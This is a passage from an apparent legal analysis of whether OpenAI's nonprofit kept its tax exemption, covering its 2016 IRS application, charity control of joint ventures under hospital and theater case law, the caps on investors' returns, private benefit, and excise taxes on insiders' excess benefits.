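OpenAI's application closely follows the research regulation. OpenAI wrote that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis", and the phrase "on a nondiscriminatory basis" comes from the regulation. It also wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", which kept it outside the exclusion for commercial work.

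It also intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. The promise of free availability is therefore very important, because a lab that owns its results and keeps them secret does not qualify as a scientific organization.

| Told to the IRS in 2016 | Later practice |
|---|---|
| Research freely available, with software under open-source licenses | Weights of its leading models kept private |
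| No role in developing commercial products | Paid subscriptions and paid access to models |
| No plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations | A for-profit arm with outside investors from 2019 |

OpenAI's assets in 2016 included a $10 million loan from Altman. By June 2026 the company's valuation was $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's research plans changed less than its business did. OpenAI told the IRS that it would train an agent to solve a wide variety of games, build a robot to do housework and develop technology that could "follow complex instructions in natural language", which ChatGPT does.

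A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's mission had stayed constant while its methods had evolved with the technology. OpenAI now believes it serves the mission best by developing products that help people solve problems, and it offers many of them for free. That may be a good argument that the products benefit people, but it doesn't show that the research is available.

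OpenAI could better justify secrecy by arguing that some results are dangerous. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's architecture, size and training method, citing both safety and competition. Competition is the kind of reason that the IRS rejected in its 1976 ruling. But that ruling deals only with secrecy for business reasons, so a lab that withheld results purely for safety would have a new and fairly sympathetic case.

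By 2023 the capped-profit company was doing the research instead of the charity. OpenAI has always maintained that the charity controls the company, and the rule on retained results covers indirect ownership and control. This weakens any argument by OpenAI that the research rules no longer applied to it because the company did the research.

### What the 2016 letter is still worth

A determination letter is the IRS's written decision that an organization is exempt. Under section 1.501(a)-1 of the Treasury regulations, a charity may rely on its letter as long as there is no substantial change in its character, purposes or methods of operation. The IRS based its decision about OpenAI on a description of a lab that would publish its work and sell nothing.

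Changing plans is not a violation. *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) quotes Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, who saw no problem as long as OpenAI reported the changes on its annual returns, which he said it had. He is right about the duty to report. But reporting a new structure on a return does not mean the IRS has approved it, and does not extend its old determination letter to cover it.

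A charity that wants more certainty can ask the IRS for a new ruling. One research charity asked about changes to its purposes and kept its exemption, according to a 2007 ruling reproduced in Tax Notes. OpenAI did not announce such a ruling when it restructured in 2025.

Without the protection of the letter, OpenAI would not automatically lose its exemption, but it would have to defend its current operations on their merits. If it failed, it could lose the exemption retroactively for several years. In one example in the IRS regulation, art dealers take over a museum's board in its third year and have the museum buy their art at inflated prices, a possibility that its application had not disclosed. The museum stops qualifying from that third year, regardless of when the IRS finds out. Insiders enriching themselves is much worse than keeping research secret, but under the same approach to timing,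 any loss of OpenAI's exemption would date from 2019 or soon after.

### A wider charitable purpose

OpenAI could avoid the research rules by claiming that its purpose is charitable in a broader sense. Ensuring that AI benefits everyone could be a charitable purpose even if a lab publishes nothing.

The text of the regulation gives this a good deal of support. Any one exempt purpose is sufficient, and an organization that qualifies under one is exempt even if its application named a different one. "Charitable" includes the advancement of science. The rule against keeping results secret only prevents a lab from qualifying "as a scientific organization". OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation gave its exempt purposes as "charitable and/or educational" and didn't list science among them.

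One objection is that this would make the research regulation nearly pointless, because any lab that failed its test could call the same work "advancement of science" and qualify without publishing. A court would probably look for some equivalent public benefit before accepting the new label. Of the reasons for secrecy, safety fits the broader purpose best, since a charity working to prevent engineered pandemics should not have to publish instructions for causing them.

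The IRS also rejected Yorba's broader claim, replying that the general public is not a charitable class because its members are not all poor, distressed or otherwise in need. This seems too strict. The same letter cites a ruling that exempted an organization for keeping a lake clean for public recreation, although the people who use a lake are not all in need either. The IRS distinguished the lake by calling it a public work, like a road or a bridge, and said software could never be one.

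The products are a bigger problem for OpenAI than the secrecy. A charity may run a business as a substantial part of its activities only if the business furthers its exempt purpose, and raising money for that purpose doesn't count. OpenAI would have to show that selling ChatGPT is itself charitable. The Yorba letter mentions a charity that kept its exemption while selling records, but that charity sold mainly to libraries and schools and recorded composers whom commercial labels mostly ignored. OpenAI, by contrast, competes with several large companies that sell chatbots. Under the commerciality doctrine, courts have also refused exemption to organizations that operate too much like ordinary businesses.

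Since the recapitalization, the OpenAI Foundation has had the safer option of basing its exemption on its grants and treating OpenAI Group as an investment that pays for them, as the Hershey trust does with its chocolate company. Its exemption then wouldn't depend on whether building AI is charitable research. But OpenAI would give up its main justification for the investors' returns.

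## Whether the charity controls the venture

OpenAI's charity developed AI through a company it shared with investors, so even if developing AI is charitable, the charity also has to show that it controlled the company. The standards for control come from court cases and IRS rulings about a play, several hospitals and a video course for schoolteachers.

### How charities came to have investors as partners

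In 1977 the Plumstead Theatre Society, a new California charity, agreed to pay half the cost of staging *First Monday in October* at the Kennedy Center in Washington. Its president, Henry Fonda, starred in the play for less than his usual pay, but Plumstead still couldn't raise its half, so it formed a limited partnership with two individuals and a film company. They put in $100,000 in return for 63.5 percent of the partnership's profits or losses on the play, which closed at a loss.

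The IRS refused Plumstead an exemption, partly because it thought the partnership served private interests. The U.S. Tax Court disagreed in *Plumstead Theatre Society, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1980). The investors had paid a reasonable price at arm's length, had no claim on Plumstead's other plays and had no say in how it ran its affairs. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit added in *Plumstead Theatre Society, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1982) that the partnership agreement reserved full management control to the charity. In a 1987 training text, the IRS still called *Plumstead* the only court decision on the subject.

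The case helps OpenAI, because Plumstead was short of money and sold investors most of the profit on a play, yet still qualified for exemption. But that was only one play, whereas OpenAI put nearly its whole operation into the capped-profit company.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) describes two hypothetical charities, each of which puts its hospital and all its other operating assets into a company it owns jointly with a for-profit hospital chain. Both charities need the money, receive a fair stake, and plan to spend their share of the profits on health grants, but the first keeps its exemption and the second loses it.

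The first charity chooses three of the five board members. A majority of the board must approve budgets, distributions, top executives and changes to the hospital's services. Under the governing documents, the duty to serve the community overrides any duty to make money for the owners. An independent company runs the hospital under a five-year contract that renews only if both parties agree.

The second charity chooses three of the six board members. Its hospital doesn't have to treat people who can't pay. A subsidiary of the chain runs the hospital, can renew its own contract, and needs the board's approval only for "unusually large" contracts. The hospital's chief executive and chief financial officer used to work for the chain, and the board members chosen by the charity would depend on them for most of their information.

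Jones dates tax law's acceptance of charities' profit-seeking partners to this ruling, though Plumstead had won its case 18 years earlier. The ruling left many questions unanswered, because the second hospital has a weaker case for exemption than the first in almost every respect and the IRS did not say which difference mattered most.

### The surgery center and the Austin hospitals

A year later, the U.S. Tax Court decided *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. In 1990 a nonprofit hospital group in Redlands, California, formed a partnership with a national chain to buy 61 percent of a profitable surgery center near its hospital. It then set up a separate charity to hold its share. The nonprofit side had supplied about 37 percent of the partnership's capital, most of it borrowed from the chain, and was entitled to 46 percent of the profits. The new charity was refused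 exemption even though the nonprofit side's share of the profits was larger than its share of the capital.

The charity and the chain each appointed two of the partnership's four managing directors, so the charity could block a decision but couldn't make one alone. An affiliate of the chain managed the center for 6 percent of the center's gross revenue, under a contract that ran for at least 15 years, and the same man signed for both sides. The center gave no free care. The hospital group was supposed to supervise quality under an agreement that lapsed after a year, and the charity's lawyers learned of the lapse about seven years later.

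The charity argued that the court should look at what the center did rather than who controlled it. The Tax Court replied that a charity can't be sure its only activity will stay charitable if it hands control to people who have no duty to put charity first. The court did not rely on any single fact. The Ninth Circuit adopted the Tax Court's finding that the charity had given up "effective control" in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001).

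St. David's, a hospital charity in Austin, made much the same argument with stronger facts. In 1996 it put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a for-profit company with 180 hospitals. St. David's said the partnership's hospitals treated everyone regardless of ability to pay. In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the Fifth Circuit did not doubt that the hospitals provided important services. But it held that a court presumes a venture serves the profit of private individuals or companies if they have "either formal or effective control" of it, and presumes the opposite if the charity keeps control.

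St. David's had plenty of rights on paper. The partnership agreement required the manager to run the hospitals to the IRS's standard for charitable ones. St. David's could veto any board decision, remove the chief executive by itself and, in some circumstances, ask to dissolve the partnership. The Fifth Circuit asked whether it could realistically use these rights:

- The veto could stop the partnership from doing something harmful but couldn't make it do anything charitable.
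- The chief executive was supposed to report on charity care every year. No report seems to have existed until after the IRS began its audit, and St. David's did not claim to have punished anyone.
- If the partnership dissolved, neither side could compete in Austin for two years. HCA would hardly notice, but St. David's worked only in Austin and would in effect cease to exist, so HCA had little reason to take the threat seriously.

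The manager was also an HCA subsidiary, and its contract could run until 2050. The court threw out a ruling in the hospital's favor and sent the case back because the facts were in dispute, but it did not find that St. David's had lost control.

The IRS has revoked exemptions on these grounds. In *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017), it cited the 1998 ruling when it revoked the exemption of a hospital's owner that had leased the hospital's operations to a for-profit company.

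The IRS is more relaxed about small ventures. Its *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004) concerns a university that trains schoolteachers by video through a company it owns equally with a business partner. Each side appoints three directors, an arrangement that had counted against the second hospital. But the venture is an insubstantial part of the university's work, so the university keeps its exemption. The university alone approves the curriculum and the instructors, while the partner chooses the locations and the camera operators. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, described the ruling as the first time the IRS had explicitly accepted that a charity doesn't always need a majority of votes. The ruling doesn't help OpenAI much, because the capped-profit company was never a small part of what the charity did.

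### How the capped-profit company compares

| Feature | What the rulings favor | OpenAI's company from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Charity chooses the majority | Governed by the charity's own board |
| Purpose | Binding documents put mission above profit | Mission took precedence over profit |
| Power to act | Charity can start things as well as block them | Full management control |
| Daily management | Managers independent of the investors | Staff with a share in the profits |
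| Bargaining position | Charity can afford to enforce its rights | Reliant on Microsoft for money and computing |

OpenAI did better on the first three features than the hospital that the IRS approved, whose partner chose two of the five board members. Even opponents of OpenAI's restructuring agree. The campaign Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general that the company had rewritten its fiduciary duties by contract to put the mission first, and the campaign wanted to keep that arrangement.

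The other two features are less favorable. In the IRS's approved example, none of the charity's decision-makers had an interest in the for-profit partner or had been promised a job for approving the deal. Jones points out that OpenAI's researchers could not have held equity in a charity but acquired equity indirectly by working for the venture. So the people whose work the board was supposed to direct had a financial reason to want the company to grow.

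Microsoft's position was also strong for a minority investor. It supplied the customized supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, and by Jones's account it had an exclusive license to the results. The Fifth Circuit worried about this kind of imbalance because St. David's had partnered with HCA out of financial necessity, while HCA only wanted to enter a new market, so St. David's may have accepted most of what HCA asked for.

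OpenAI's main defense of its investors' returns is that it could not have continued without their money. The more desperate the charity was for capital, the stronger that defense is, but the harder it is to believe that the charity bargained as an equal.

### November 2023

The charity's board had the legal power to fire the chief executive, and did so in November 2023. Five days later he returned to the job under a new board.

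Jones concludes that the charity "retained legal control" but that Microsoft had "more potent economic control". In his account, Microsoft engineered Altman's return by offering jobs to researchers who already had a stake in the company's value. Neither the charity nor the company could operate without those researchers, so the board had no choice.

OpenAI told California's attorney general that Microsoft had never controlled it, "either as a matter of corporate governance or as a matter of antitrust law". It said Microsoft had no board seat, had bargained at arm's length, and had an observer who stayed out of any part of a meeting that could create a conflict. OpenAI attributes Altman's return to support from "virtually all" employees, and says there is "zero support" for the claim that the employees acted for money.

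OpenAI could be right about corporate governance and antitrust and still fail the tax test, because that test also covers effective control. The IRS made this point in 1998 when it discussed *est of Hawaii*, a case about a nonprofit tied to a group of for-profit companies. The companies had no structural control over the nonprofit and charged it reasonable amounts, but it failed because their contracts let them use it for their own ends. An empty board seat and a fair price therefore help OpenAI but don't guarantee that it passes.

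The board's position in 2023 also resembled that of St. David's. If the board had refused to give in, most of the staff might have gone to Microsoft, leaving the charity in control of a company with few employees. The board could fire Altman only with ruinous harm to the charity, while its largest investor would suffer much less.

Still, Jones probably overstates Microsoft's role. About 95 percent of the staff had threatened to leave, and very few boards of any kind could have resisted that. OpenAI's researchers were also in high demand, and other companies would have hired many of them. Microsoft's offer made the threat more credible because everyone could go to the same place at once, but it did not create the staff's loyalty to Altman.

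For tax purposes, it may not matter much whether Microsoft or the staff prevailed. The Fifth Circuit's presumption applies to private individuals as well as companies, and the court cited an earlier case in which one doctor's dominance over a hospital counted against the hospital's exemption. If a chief executive and employees with a share in the profits could overrule the charity's board, the critics may be right that the charity lacked effective control, even if they misidentified who had it.

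The episode may also count in the structure's favor. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* notes that most of the directors who fired Altman were independent and had no stake in the for-profit business. The directors seem to have worried that they could no longer supervise him, and if so, they were doing their duty, in the paper's view. OpenAI says it has since added independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline.

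A court would weigh all this together, as the Tax Court did in *Redlands*, and one defeat in more than six years might not be decisive. But that defeat came in the most public test of the board's power. The best evidence for OpenAI would be a board decision that cost the investors a lot of money for the sake of the mission and was not reversed.

### Partnerships and corporations

These cases all involve partnerships, and the IRS treats a partnership's activities as those of its partners. It based this partly on a 1961 case about a bad debt, in which the Tax Court said that a partner in a business is himself engaged in business. A charity that is a partner in a surgery center is therefore treated as performing surgery, whatever its share. *Redlands* involved a partnership that owned part of another partnership, and both sides agreed that the surgery center's work was the charity's own.

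The law treats corporations differently. In *Moline Properties v. Commissioner* (1943), a company that held Florida real estate argued that its gains should be taxed to its only shareholder. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a corporation that has a business purpose or carries on a business is a separate taxpayer, even if one person owns all of it. So a charity that owns a corporation is normally just a shareholder, and the corporation's business is not treated as the charity's.

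This rule has two main exceptions. The IRS can disregard a corporation that is a sham, with no real business purpose or activity. It can also attribute a subsidiary's activities to a parent that runs it so closely that it is only the parent's agent. *Choice of Entity Corner*, an article for practitioners, describes charities that avoided attribution by staying out of their subsidiaries' daily management and dealing with them at arm's length. The article also says the same test applies to partnerships, but this claim conflicts with the 1998 ruling.

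OpenAI's for-profit arm began as a limited partnership, and the operating business was later a limited liability company with several owners. Both are partnerships for tax purposes unless they elect to be taxed as corporations. A charity must list its related partnerships and corporations separately on Schedule R of its Form 990, so an election would show up there. Jones analyzes the venture as a partnership. If he is right, the exemption rules treated the charity as selling ChatGPT subscriptions itself until October 2025.

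That changed with the recapitalization, because OpenAI Group PBC is a corporation. Its activities normally no longer count as the charity's, and the 1998 ruling no longer applies directly. This makes the exemption safer in future years but doesn't protect it for 2019 to 2025. It also means the OpenAI Foundation can't easily claim the company's good works, such as free access to ChatGPT, as its own charitable activity.

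The change also partly reverses the effect of control. A charity in a partnership needs as much control as it can get, but a charity that owns shares in a corporation risks having the corporation's activities attributed to it if it runs the business from day to day. Choosing the directors is safe enough, and JD Supra's *Key Considerations for Creating a For-Profit Subsidiary of a Public Charity* recommends that the parent have the right to appoint and remove them. Regularly deciding which models the company could release would be less clearly safe.

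Control still matters for private benefit, whatever the company's legal form. The Foundation's shares and voting rights are charitable assets. If it used them mainly to enrich other shareholders, it would serve private interests even though the IRS attributed none of the company's sales to it.

### The control that remains

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", as well as the power to choose the company's board, according to Bracy and her coauthor Orson Aguilar. The company's articles of incorporation don't define that phrase. Delaying a model that hasn't been tested properly would surely qualify, but refusing to sell a safe model to a particular government might not. In May 2025 OpenAI also said that the Foundation would have to consent to any sale of the company or change in its mission.

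The directors' general duty is weaker than it was. The old company's documents put the mission first, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance it against other interests. The duty was much stronger at the approved hospital, whose documents required the board to serve the community regardless of the effect on profit. The Foundation's authority over safety makes up for some of the difference, but it doesn't obviously cover pricing or who gets access to the best models.

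The overlap between the two boards is a bigger practical weakness. If the Foundation had wanted to replace the company's whole board at closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors would have been voting to remove themselves. The overlap keeps the two boards from diverging, but it leaves almost nobody to look at the company purely from the charity's side. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits and foundations have raised concerns about the Foundation's independence.

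The exception is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. He can judge whether a model is safe without also owing a duty to the company's shareholders. This is a useful protection in safety, the area where the Foundation has the most authority.

Bracy and Aguilar want the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI warn investors that the Foundation might put its mission ahead of the share price. The Foundation has the legal power to do that, but the charity had similar powers in 2023. If the board fired a popular chief executive now, employees could have even more money at stake than they did then, because their returns are no longer capped.

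## Whether investors' returns are incidental

The rule against private benefit covers ventures that a charity firmly controls but runs mainly for the investors. Court decisions have depended less on the size of the benefit than on the organization's purpose, although arguments about OpenAI are usually about how much its investors might make.

### The two-part test

The Treasury regulation Jones quotes requires a charity to serve "a public rather than a private interest" and puts the burden of proof on the charity. In a 1978 internal memorandum, IRS lawyers explained that a private benefit is incidental only if it is small relative to the public benefit and a necessary by-product of the charitable work, meaning that the charity can't do the good without it.

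The group that kept a lake clean for public recreation passed both parts of the test. People with houses on the shore gained from its work, but nobody could have cleaned the lake for the town without benefiting them too, and the town gained much more. In 1975 the IRS refused charitable status to residents who had organized to beautify their own city block, because they were largely increasing the value of their own property.

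In 1991, IRS lawyers considered hospitals that had sold their doctors the future profits of a department. They wrote that the private benefit should be weighed against the public benefit of that deal, not against everything the hospital did. For OpenAI, this would mean weighing Microsoft's returns against the public benefit of the work Microsoft's money made possible. This test would restrict OpenAI less than it restricted the hospitals, because outside money paid for most of what OpenAI did after 2019.

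The first part of the test is looser than the word "necessary" suggests. Jones points out that under the 1998 ruling on hospital ventures, the charity didn't have to prove that it needed to share profits with an investor. It was enough that the deal would "better serve" the community.

### Outsiders in court

In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court considered a school that trained campaign managers and other political staff. The school had grown out of a program run by the National Republican Congressional Committee, a Republican trust funded it, and the graduates it could trace had gone to work for Republicans. Nobody had overpaid for anything, and the school argued that the law prohibited only benefits to insiders. The court disagreed. It accepted that the teaching was educational and that the students could properly benefit, but held that the school also gave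 Republican candidates a substantial benefit. A school may train workers for a whole industry because many competing employers gain, but this one served a single party, and the party's millions of members did not change the result.

In *est of Hawaii*, the nonprofit taught Werner Erhard's self-improvement seminars under license from companies that owned the material, controlled the trainers and set the tuition. Its right to teach the program depended on its being tax-exempt. The court denied it exemption, and reasonable fees would not have changed the result.

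*United Cancer Council v. Commissioner* is much more helpful to OpenAI. In 1984 the council, a small cancer charity that was nearly bankrupt, signed a five-year contract with a fundraising company, Watson & Hughey. The company advanced the costs of the mailings and got rights to the donor list. The campaign raised about $28.8 million, but roughly $26.5 million went to expenses, including the company's fees, leaving the charity about $2.3 million. The IRS revoked the charity's exemption, and the Tax Court upheld the revocation, treating the company as an insider because it had so much power over the charity's finances.

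The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision in 1999. The company had negotiated at arm's length with a charity it didn't control, and a desperate charity may have to accept poor terms. The court worried that the IRS could otherwise revoke the exemption of any charity that made a bad bargain. But it sent the case back for the Tax Court to consider whether the charity had conferred a private benefit on the company. It suggested that a board careless enough to waste a charity's assets might confer such a benefit even on an outsider. The two sides settled before the Tax Court ruled on that question.

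John Colombo, a tax scholar at the University of Illinois, complained in *In Search of Private Benefit* (2006) that the private benefit doctrine had no clear content and that the IRS could use it against almost any transaction it disliked. The cases support him. Under *American Campaign Academy*, a charity can fail the test without paying anyone too much, while *United Cancer Council* suggests that a charity might pass after keeping 8 percent of what it raised. Neither case sets a percentage that a lab could use in planning.

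### What the caps were

If returns were capped at 100 times the investment, an investor who put $1 billion into OpenAI could receive $100 billion before any surplus from that stake went to the nonprofit. Few investors had that cap. OpenAI (2019) wrote when it announced the capped-profit company that the 100-times cap applied to the first round, that it negotiated the cap with each partner, and that it expected lower multiples later.

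Microsoft was not in the first round. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn 2019) reported that the round included Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap. Court documents described by GeekWire, a technology news site, show that Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the limited partners' contributions. The other limited partners had therefore contributed about $176 million, and if they all had the highest cap, they could receive up to about $18 billion.

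Jones's figure of up to $1.3 trillion for Microsoft is about 14 times too high, because it applies the 100-times cap to the company's whole $13 billion investment. According to documents described by Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up with ChatGPT*, Microsoft's profit was capped at the $92 billion that the petitioners cited, about seven times its investment. This fits with Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now", quoted in a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

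OpenAI would still have had to be enormously profitable for Microsoft to reach the cap:

- Microsoft took 75 percent of profits until it had $13 billion, which required about $17 billion of profit.
- It then took 49 percent until it had another $92 billion, which required about $188 billion more.

The total is about $205 billion. Kahn estimated that Microsoft would need about a decade, assuming that OpenAI would make $350 million in 2024 and double its profit every year.

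The cap was also going to rise. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Musk's lawyer showed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected the $92 billion return. GeekWire reported that a footnote described a 20 percent annual increase starting in 2025. If that compounded on the full amount, the figure would pass $190 billion after four increases and $560 billion after ten. A cap that takes a decade to reach limits investors' returns much less if it grows sixfold over that decade.

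*Inside the structure of OpenAI's looming new investment from Microsoft and VCs* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) reports that venture capital funds that bought shares from existing holders in 2023 could receive up to $150 billion. Adding Microsoft's $92 billion and the first round's $18 billion gives about $260 billion. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine put the total at about $272 billion, as cited in a hostile blog post, thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

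The table compares the caps with the ordinary shares that replaced them, using Levine's figure. It leaves out the annual increases, money from later investors and the Foundation's warrant. Its first row uses the profit split that the petitioners described.

| Total profit paid out | To private holders under the caps | To private holders with 74 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | About $98 billion | $74 billion |
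| $1 trillion | $272 billion | $740 billion |
| $10 trillion | $272 billion | $7.4 trillion |

The caps on investors' returns would benefit the charity only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which OpenAI publicly said was its goal.

### Whether large returns can be incidental

OpenAI's side can argue that the returns were incidental, however large, because nobody would have invested for less. An investor with a 1 percent chance of getting back 100 times the stake, and otherwise nothing, only breaks even on average. On Microsoft's terms, the break-even chance was about one in eight, without any compensation for the wait. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. A huge payment to a few successful investors can therefore be ordinary compensation for risk, and the charity would owe it only if the venture had produced something very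 valuable.

That argument is fairly strong on the first part of the test. It is too broad on the second, because nearly every successful technology company would pass if customers' gains counted as public benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers.

OpenAI also has little other public benefit to weigh against its investors' returns. Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source technology that it had produced. There may have been some he didn't know of, and OpenAI published research and open-source software in its early years. But most of the public benefit since 2019 would have to come from the company's own products.

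The opposing argument is that a cap nobody expects to reach isn't a limit. Jones calls OpenAI's cap "theoretical, at best" and doubts that the investors gave up any more profit than they would have in a taxable start-up. Before Microsoft invested, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in a July 2019 email published by GeekWire that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected Microsoft to make more from selling cloud computing to OpenAI than from the investment, and the cap didn't cover those sales.

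Hood's email is good evidence of what Microsoft believed in 2019, but by 2025 the cap looked much more constraining. After the recapitalization, OpenAI valued Microsoft's new stake at about $135 billion. Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft could have received at most $105 billion over many years, before the annual increases. Other investors had made their money conditional on a new structure. Investors seem more likely to have resisted the limits because they expected them to cost money than because, as Jones infers, they won't accept even theoretical limits.

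The law never required a cap on investors' returns. The investors in Plumstead's play had an uncapped share of its profits, and the theater company still qualified for tax exemption. OpenAI's caps were useful evidence that the venture existed for the public, but removing them doesn't prove otherwise.

### Whether a market-rate return can be improper

A more basic defense is that a fair trade confers no benefit. If an investor pays $10 billion for rights worth $10 billion, the charity has given nothing away, whatever those rights are worth later. On this view, the cap is just one of the terms that a fair price reflects, since an investor pays less for a capped share than for an uncapped one.

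This can't be the whole law, because *est of Hawaii* would then be wrongly decided. A fair price shows that the charity didn't lose on the deal, but not whom the charity was working for. Jones similarly said in *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems* (Hetzner, 2024) that profit and mission can conflict without endangering the exemption, so long as the nonprofit's goal takes precedence.

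OpenAI is in a better position than est of Hawaii was. Erhard's companies already owned the seminars and used the nonprofit to sell them, whereas OpenAI's charity began the research and later brought in investors to pay for more of it. OpenAI's contracts put the mission ahead of profit, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

What happened in practice gives less support to the view that investors' returns were incidental. Former employees told Kahn that Microsoft's 2019 investment had pushed OpenAI toward commercial products and language models, at the expense of other research. In 2021, while negotiating for more money, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, he told employees that Microsoft required $100 million in revenue to justify its next investment, according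 to notes by Mira Murati, then a senior executive.

Musk's lawyers selected these documents, and a chief executive asking for billions will naturally flatter the investor. Language models also turned out to be an extremely good research direction, so work that suited Microsoft may also have served the mission. But a court that asked whom OpenAI was working for would find the emails more damaging than the $92 billion.

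The order of payment also weakens the case that investors' returns are incidental. In the hospital venture that the IRS approved in 1998, each owner received distributions in proportion to its stake. At OpenAI, Microsoft's 75 percent came first, which in effect gave Microsoft a preference over the charity. A preference can be a fair term for a risky investment, and the Seventh Circuit would probably have taken the charity's need into account. But the court left open the possibility that a charity's carelessness could create a private benefit, and OpenAI would come closer to that if Schizer was right that its board gave up value without properly evaluating what it got in return.

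A market-rate return to an outside investor is probably not improper by itself. It becomes a problem if the charity didn't need the money, agreed to the terms carelessly, or ran the venture for the investor's purposes.

### After the caps

The answer is the same for anyone who has bought shares at a market price since October 2025. The case for it is a little stronger because all shareholders now gain in proportion to their stakes, which is closer to the approved hospital's arrangement than the old order of payment was.

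Investors who already held capped interests are a harder case. They invested on the understanding that their returns would be capped, and OpenAI then removed the cap. thezvi argues that OpenAI didn't need to do this to raise more money, because it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and left the old caps in place. If so, the extra return fails the first part of the test, because OpenAI didn't need to pay again for capital it already had.

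OpenAI's best answer is that it couldn't restructure without Microsoft's consent. A financing led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank depended on the recapitalization, and Microsoft had held approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure since 2019. Microsoft may have consented partly because the cap on its returns was removed. It also made concessions, including giving up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, although OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

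This makes the necessity real, but OpenAI created it by giving Microsoft the veto. The veto also explains only Microsoft's gain. The early venture investors had put in far less, and Microsoft could outvote them, so OpenAI would need another reason for lifting their caps, or evidence that they gave up something of equal value in the exchange.

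## Whether insiders take more than they give

When OpenAI lifted the caps on returns in October 2025, employees' and outside investors' interests became ordinary shares. Some of those employees are insiders, so the ban on inurement applies to what they received. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has the largest insider stake on the public record. He disclosed that it was worth nearly $30 billion, according to a Reuters report from the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited.

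### What inurement covers

The statute bars a charity's "net earnings" from going to insiders. Courts and the IRS apply this ban to any use of a charity's assets, not just to dividends. The Congressional Research Service gives as examples cheap loans, excessive rent, personal use of the charity's property and unreasonable pay. In one case it cites, a charity sold its hospital to its own board members for much less than it was worth.

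Reasonable pay is not inurement, however high it is, so a lab's founder can become very rich without breaking the rule if their work was worth that much.

Before 1996, the IRS could penalize inurement only by revoking the charity's exemption. This punished the charity for what an insider had taken, and the insider could keep the money. In 1993 the head of the IRS asked Congress for a milder penalty, and three years later Congress enacted section 4958, which taxes the insider. Section 4958 applies to public charities, and OpenAI says its nonprofit is one. Private foundations face stricter rules on self-dealing.

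### Disqualified persons

The tax falls on "disqualified persons", roughly the statute's term for insiders. According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024), every voting director, the chief executive and the chief financial officer automatically qualify. Their close relatives also count, as does any corporation in which disqualified persons hold more than 35 percent of the votes.

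Other people, such as founders and large donors, count as disqualified persons if they actually had substantial influence over the charity. In 2021 the Tax Court held that Vincent Fumo, a former state legislator, was a disqualified person at a charity where he had no title. He had founded it, raised its money and used his position in the legislature to get it government funding.

The status lasts for five years after the influence ends, so a director cannot avoid it by resigning the day before selling the charity an overpriced building.

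OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists nine voting directors of the nonprofit, all of whom are disqualified persons. Altman qualifies both as a director and as chief executive. Brockman lost his board seat in November 2023, but the look-back covers him until November 2028. He was still a disqualified person at the time of the recapitalization, even if his role as president of the business gave him no influence over the charity. Most of OpenAI's researchers are not disqualified persons, regardless of how much stock they own.

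### What the tax costs

The tax applies to an excess benefit, which is the value an insider receives minus the value the insider gives. If a charity pays its chief executive $10 million more than the job is worth, the chief executive owes 25 percent of the excess, or $2.5 million, and has to repay the $10 million with interest. A chief executive who doesn't repay it in time owes a second tax of 200 percent, or $20 million.

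Directors and officers who knowingly took part owe 10 percent of the excess. That would be $1 million, but the law caps it at $20,000 per transaction. The cap applies to any excess above $200,000. The table also includes a larger case, in which the excess equals 1 percent of a $30 billion stake.

| | $10 million excess | $300 million excess |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tax on the insider | $2.5 million | $75 million |
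| Repayment, before interest | $10 million | $300 million |
| Further tax if not repaid | $20 million | $600 million |
| Tax on managers who knew | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The tax is severe for an insider who refuses to repay, but wealthy directors have little reason to worry about it. They can usually avoid even the $20,000 by relying on a reasoned written opinion from a lawyer or valuation expert.

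The IRS calls repayment "correction". The insider has to pay in cash, not with a promissory note. An insider who corrects the excess before the deadline avoids the 200 percent tax, and the IRS may also cancel the 25 percent tax if the insider had reasonable cause and wasn't willfully neglectful.

An insider must repay the original excess plus interest at a federal rate, which favors people whose shares later rose sharply in value. A founder who received $10 million too much stock in 2019 could apparently repay $10 million with interest and keep the stock, even if it were now worth a hundred times as much.

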